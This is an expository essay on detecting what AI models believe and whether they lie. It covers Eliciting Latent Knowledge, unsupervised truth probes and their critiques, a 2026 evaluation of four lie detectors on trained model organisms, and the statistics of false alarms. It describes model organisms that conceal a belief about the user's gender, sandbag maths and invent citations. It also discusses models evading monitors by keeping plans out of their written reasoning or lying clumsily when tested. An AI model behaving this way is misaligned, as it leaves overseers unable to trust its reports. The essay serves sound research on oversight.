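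The obvious solution is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers the hard ones honestly.

Two different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when we need the reporter. The training data can't favour the direct translator, because people supplied the answers counted as correct. If those people ever made a mistake, the human simulator would score higher by giving the same wrong answer.

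Suppose a model trained to predict patients' outcomes has picked up from their records that two drugs are dangerous together, although every textbook lists them as safe. Pharmacists train a reporter to answer questions about what the model believes, using drug pairs they are sure about. Asked about this pair, a direct translator, which reports the model's belief, would answer "dangerous", and a human simulator, which predicts what the pharmacists would say, would answer "safe". The hospital can't tell from the reporter's perfect record on the other pairs which kind it has.

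### One imaginable failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case. They describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a situation where that method would produce the wrong reporter. The breaker only has to show that the situation is coherent, not that it is likely.

In one round, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the operator picks one of a hundred software flaws that a person might think of exploiting. A reporter that simulates a casual observer would often miss the trick and lose points, so this training seems to favour the direct translator. The breaker replies that a reporter could simulate an observer who patiently checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would do well in training but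 still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. The builder then suggests using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than any process that also explains it to people.

This test is extremely strict, and it could reject a method that would work on every model ever built. Christiano and colleagues accepted that because they feared that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find others. They also expected the test to save time, since they could rule out ideas on paper without running experiments. Their argument is reasonable as long as nobody can estimate how often training would produce a human simulator, but with such an estimate, a method that fails one time in a million might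 be well worth having.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of what it means for a predictor to "know" something and leaves the final judgment to people. It does list signs that together make a strong case. The question should be about something definite in the world, and the model should understand how people use the words in it. Some feature of the model's computation should also track the fact in question, and the model should predict better because it does. The paper's example, whether someone has tampered with the camera whose footage the model predicts, easily meets these criteria.

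*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets unclear cases aside. If people who believe that miasma causes flu ask an AI that thinks in terms of viruses whether there is miasma in the room, neither "yes" nor "no" is plainly right, and the report doesn't count it as a failure if the AI gives the wrong one. This lets the report ask for a method that never fails in clear cases, without having to settle what knowledge is first. Its list doesn't mention stakes either, and the predictor's knowledge of the tampering is the same whether the diamond is priceless or made of glass.

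### Looking for truth without labels

If labels from people are the problem, one could try to do without them. Collin Burns and colleagues did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took yes-or-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "yes" (*x*<sup>+</sup>) and once with "no" (*x*<sup>−</sup>). They recorded the model's internal activity for both versions. From each "yes" version they subtracted the average activity of all the "yes" versions, and did the same for "no", so that a probe couldn't simply detect which word was there. Then they trained a probe *p*, which gives each version a number between 0 and 1, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

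[*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))]² + min{*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)}².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also meet this condition, so the second term is smaller when one of the two numbers is near 0. If a probe outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the first term is 0.01, the second is 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 for both, the loss is 0.25.

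The probe is trained without labels showing which answers are right. Even so, across six models and ten sets of questions, it was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when the prompt pushed a model towards wrong answers. It therefore seemed to offer a way to find out what a model takes to be true, whatever the model says. From the start, though, the probe could only sort answers into two groups, and someone had to decide which group was the true one, because exchanging *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) for every question leaves the loss unchanged.

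Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more serious problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A probe can achieve a low loss by tracking any property that a claim has exactly when its negation lacks it. Truth is one such property, but being what most people believe is roughly another, and a probe that tracked common belief would be another human simulator. When they trained probes this way on statements and their negations, the loss was low, but the probes were often not much better than chance at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

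Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues then proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the property needn't have anything to do with the claim. For any feature that a question either has or lacks, a probe can give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. This also happened in their experiments. When they added a random word, such as "banana", to the questions, the probe often learned which word they had added. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to pick up her opinion.

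A low loss shows that a probe has found something consistent, which may not be what the model believes. Most later detectors have gone back to learning from labelled examples of lies and honest answers, which requires someone to know that the labels are right.

### Two hopes and four detectors

The most thorough test of such detectors is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which AISI published in June 2026. The paper first distinguishes two things people might want from a lie detector.

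The *weak hope* for a lie detector is that it will be one of several useful tools for auditing a model. It could serve that purpose even if it responded to misbehaviour in general rather than specifically to lying, because other tools and people would follow up. The *strong hope* is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, even if the model is dishonest. One example is the claim, with a probability of at least 95%, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer might base a case for releasing a model on such a claim.

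There is a case for settling for the weak hope. We want to prevent harm whatever the model believes, and a model might have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case even a perfectly honest answer wouldn't reveal the goal. But the most dangerous models may be ones that know their goals, since they would need that knowledge to carry out a plan over many conversations without getting caught. Evidence that a model had a goal behind a dangerous action would also be a reason to expect more such actions, when the single action might otherwise have been a fluke.

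They tested four detectors. The first is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads a model's written reasoning and answer, but not its instructions, and rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection. The second, the Apollo probe, reads the model's internal activity while it answers. For the third, which is new, they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read its internal activity as it answers yes or no, so the detector can catch a lie even when the model denies it. For the fourth, they ask the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation and look for a pattern in the probabilities of its replies. They set the cut-off for each detector except the judge so that it would flag 1% of a set of ordinary answers.

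In the first test, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and had it answer them again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. They tested 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Encouragingly, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

The second test used 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show some behaviour so that they can study it. These were built from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One acted on a hidden belief that the user was a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "allée". When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then answered that it had no information about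 the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, or made up citations about AI safety.

The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it lets through. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
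| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These figures are medians. On the trained lies, two of the three detectors performed at or barely above chance. The judge that reads the reasoning did best, at 0.82.

Part of the drop may come from the cut-offs. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the chance that a detector will score a random lie above a random honest answer. For the Apollo probe it fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still contained some information about which answers were lies, but a cut-off chosen on ordinary answers no longer separated the lies from the honest answers.

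The detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen models to keep the secret about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already did badly, so that kind of lie was too different from the lies they were built to detect. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 in that test, and did badly only when the models had learned to keep the secret through training.

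EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found something similar in a contest for lie detectors. Probes did fairly well in single scenarios, but each of the five linear probes it tested tended to mark honest answers as lies and lies as honest on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Anthropic has suggested that detectors learn the wrong features because researchers train them on lies that the model didn't come up with itself. That can't be the whole explanation, since the "did you lie?" probe learned from the tested model's own lies and still lost much of its accuracy.

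### Who checks the answer key?

To score a lie detector, you need statements that you are sure are lies. The study uses a version of the belief definition of lying, so you first have to establish what the model believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has already caught, and it can't measure how well the detector would catch the lies that method missed.

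Many earlier tests of lie detectors hadn't established that the models believed something other than what they said. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex, as Smith and colleagues had warned. In either case, a detector that didn't flag the claim as a lie was right, but the researchers marked it wrong.

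Their solution was to keep only the conversations in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This makes the labels much more trustworthy, but it also explains part of the judge's score of 0.82, because the judge reads the same reasoning that the researchers used to decide which answers were lies. This filter would also have excluded any model that lied without writing anything incriminating, which is the kind of model we would most like the judge to catch.

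Reasoning can also be for show, particularly in models that learned from examples of reasoning. So the researchers tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The two versions of the gender organism acted on the belief in 60% and 78% of cases, and the organisms that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. Rates below 100% are expected, because a model can often give a good answer without using the belief. These results are decent evidence that the beliefs were real, but the method doesn't help with lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

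### Four out of five alarms are false

As with MASK's automated grader, the share of flagged answers that are actually lies depends on how common lies are. The detector's 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that 82% of the answers it flags are lies.

Suppose that a detector correctly classifies 82% of lies and 82% of honest answers, and that 5% of a model's answers are lies. Out of 10,000 answers, we would expect the following.

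| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 410 | 90 | 500 |
| Honest answers | 1,710 | 7,790 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,120 | 7,880 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,120 flagged answers, 410 (about 19%) are lies. Honest answers outnumber lies by so much that even a modest error rate on the honest ones produces most of the flags.

This is still a good tool for deciding what to read. An auditor who reads only the flagged answers covers 21% of the material and sees 82% of the lies. She would have to read about 8,200 answers at random to see 410 lies. If checking a false alarm takes her two minutes and a missed lie could hide something serious, she should certainly use the tool.

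A flag would be a bad basis for telling the public that the model lied in a particular case, because about four in five of those accusations would be false. It would be just as bad to penalise the model automatically in training for every flagged answer, since most of the penalties would fall on honest answers. Acting on a flag makes sense only if missing a lie is more than about 4.2 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, because there are about 4.2 false alarms for every lie flagged.

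If the detector is used to clear answers, 90 of the 7,880 it lets through are lies, or about 1.1%. That is much lower than 5%, but a hospital that can accept at most a 1% chance of error would still have to look the drugs up, even if lying were the only way the model could go wrong.

Balanced accuracy alone doesn't determine how often a flag is right. A detector that catches only 65% of lies but flags only 1% of honest answers also scores 0.82. In 10,000 answers, 5% of them lies, it would flag 325 lies and 95 honest answers, so a flag would be right 77% of the time. Anyone buying a detector should ask for the two rates separately and ask how the seller set the cut-off. The researchers who introduced the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the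 cut-off, and correcting it lowered the 96% to 73.2%.

Combining several detectors could help a great deal in principle. With the 82% detector, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is a lie by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The odds start at 1 to 19, so two flags from detectors with unrelated errors would raise the probability of a lie to 52%, three to 83% and four to 96%. But detectors applied to the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If training has made a false denial nearly automatic, all four may miss it, and if one detector wrongly flags an honest answer about deception, the others may too.

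### Ninety-five per cent sure that it has no such goal

The strong hope concerns the opposite conclusion, that a model has nothing to hide. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that her new model has a dangerous goal and would lie about it, so she is already 95% sure that it doesn't before running any detector. If she asks the model about the goal and the 82% detector doesn't flag its denial, the chance falls to about 1.1%. A regulator who starts at 50% and sees the same result ends up at 18%, and so is only 82% sure that the model has no such goal. Readers can therefore learn little about the detector from the phrase "with 95% confidence" unless they also know the starting probability, and people disagree widely about that.

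Both also assumed that the detector would catch 82% of the lies told by a model with a dangerous goal. Nobody has measured that rate, because nobody has a collection of highly capable models known to have such goals. If the detector flagged that model's denials only as often as it flags honest denials, a clean result would not change the 5% or the 50%.

Cooney and colleagues list further conditions for making the claim. Researchers would have to rule out the possibility that a capable model recognised they were testing a lie detector, lied clumsily during the test and saved its better lies for later. The model organisms in the test would also need to be at least as hard to catch as anything ordinary training might produce, and nobody in this study trained them to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for now and that the weak hope remains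 plausible. The second conclusion is cautious enough, given that the best probe on one of the models reached only 0.91 even on prompted lies, which are the easy kind.

### Reading thoughts that the model doesn't write down

The judge that reads written reasoning may also get worse with time. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives this as one reason for a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The judge has nothing to read if a model can work out a lie without writing anything down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

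One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to do this. The first copy describes the internal activity, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

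Christiano and colleagues asked for a way to find beliefs that a model doesn't report. This method does that, but without a guarantee that its descriptions are true. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and doesn't directly reward accuracy about what the model was thinking, so a description could contain a mistake that the second copy had learned to ignore. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

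Some of the monitors Anthropic now runs on deployed models use tools that translate internal activity into text. But Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This puts the weak hope into practice, since the company relies on the tools, alongside other safeguards, to raise an alarm but not yet to conclude that nothing is wrong.

### Which standard is higher?

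Moving from the weak hope to the strong one greatly raises the standard of proof, for the reason Rudner gave about accepting hypotheses. Suppose a developer's probe suggests that a model knows it has sabotaged a test. That may be enough evidence for her to assign someone to investigate, but not to publish the accusation. To publish, she needs a better probe or a second source of evidence. Neither would change the model, and the same facts about it would make the accusation true in both cases. The worst-case demand in the story of the diamond is also a demand for proof, though it applies to a whole method rather than to one verdict.

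If knowledge depends on stakes, as defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold, then what a developer knows about her model may depend on how it will be used. With a 1.1% chance of being wrong, she might know that the model has no dangerous goal if it only recommends films, but not if it will control a power grid. Her knowledge would then vary with the stakes, but it doesn't follow that the model's own beliefs vary with what it controls. A defender of pragmatic encroachment and a classic invariantist could disagree about whether to say that she knows and still run the same tests on the model.

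The two hopes also differ in how much they depend on belief, which can look like a change in the standard for believing. The weak hope needs only a detector that responds to general misbehaviour, so it doesn't matter much whether the model believes anything. The strong hope is about belief itself, so it needs a definition. Cooney and colleagues chose a fairly demanding one, which requires the model to be aware, during the conversation in which it makes a statement, that the statement is false. Some earlier researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model showed the contrary belief in any context. The stricter definition gives a detector something to find at the moment of the lie. That is a sensible reason to adopt it, and it applies equally to lies about serious matters and lies about trivia.

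People may report that a model has no belief when they have only failed to find proof of one. MASK's "no belief" category carries the same risk. If a company announced that its model "had no hidden belief" because none appeared in its written reasoning, a model that had learned to keep its plans out of that reasoning would count as having no plans.
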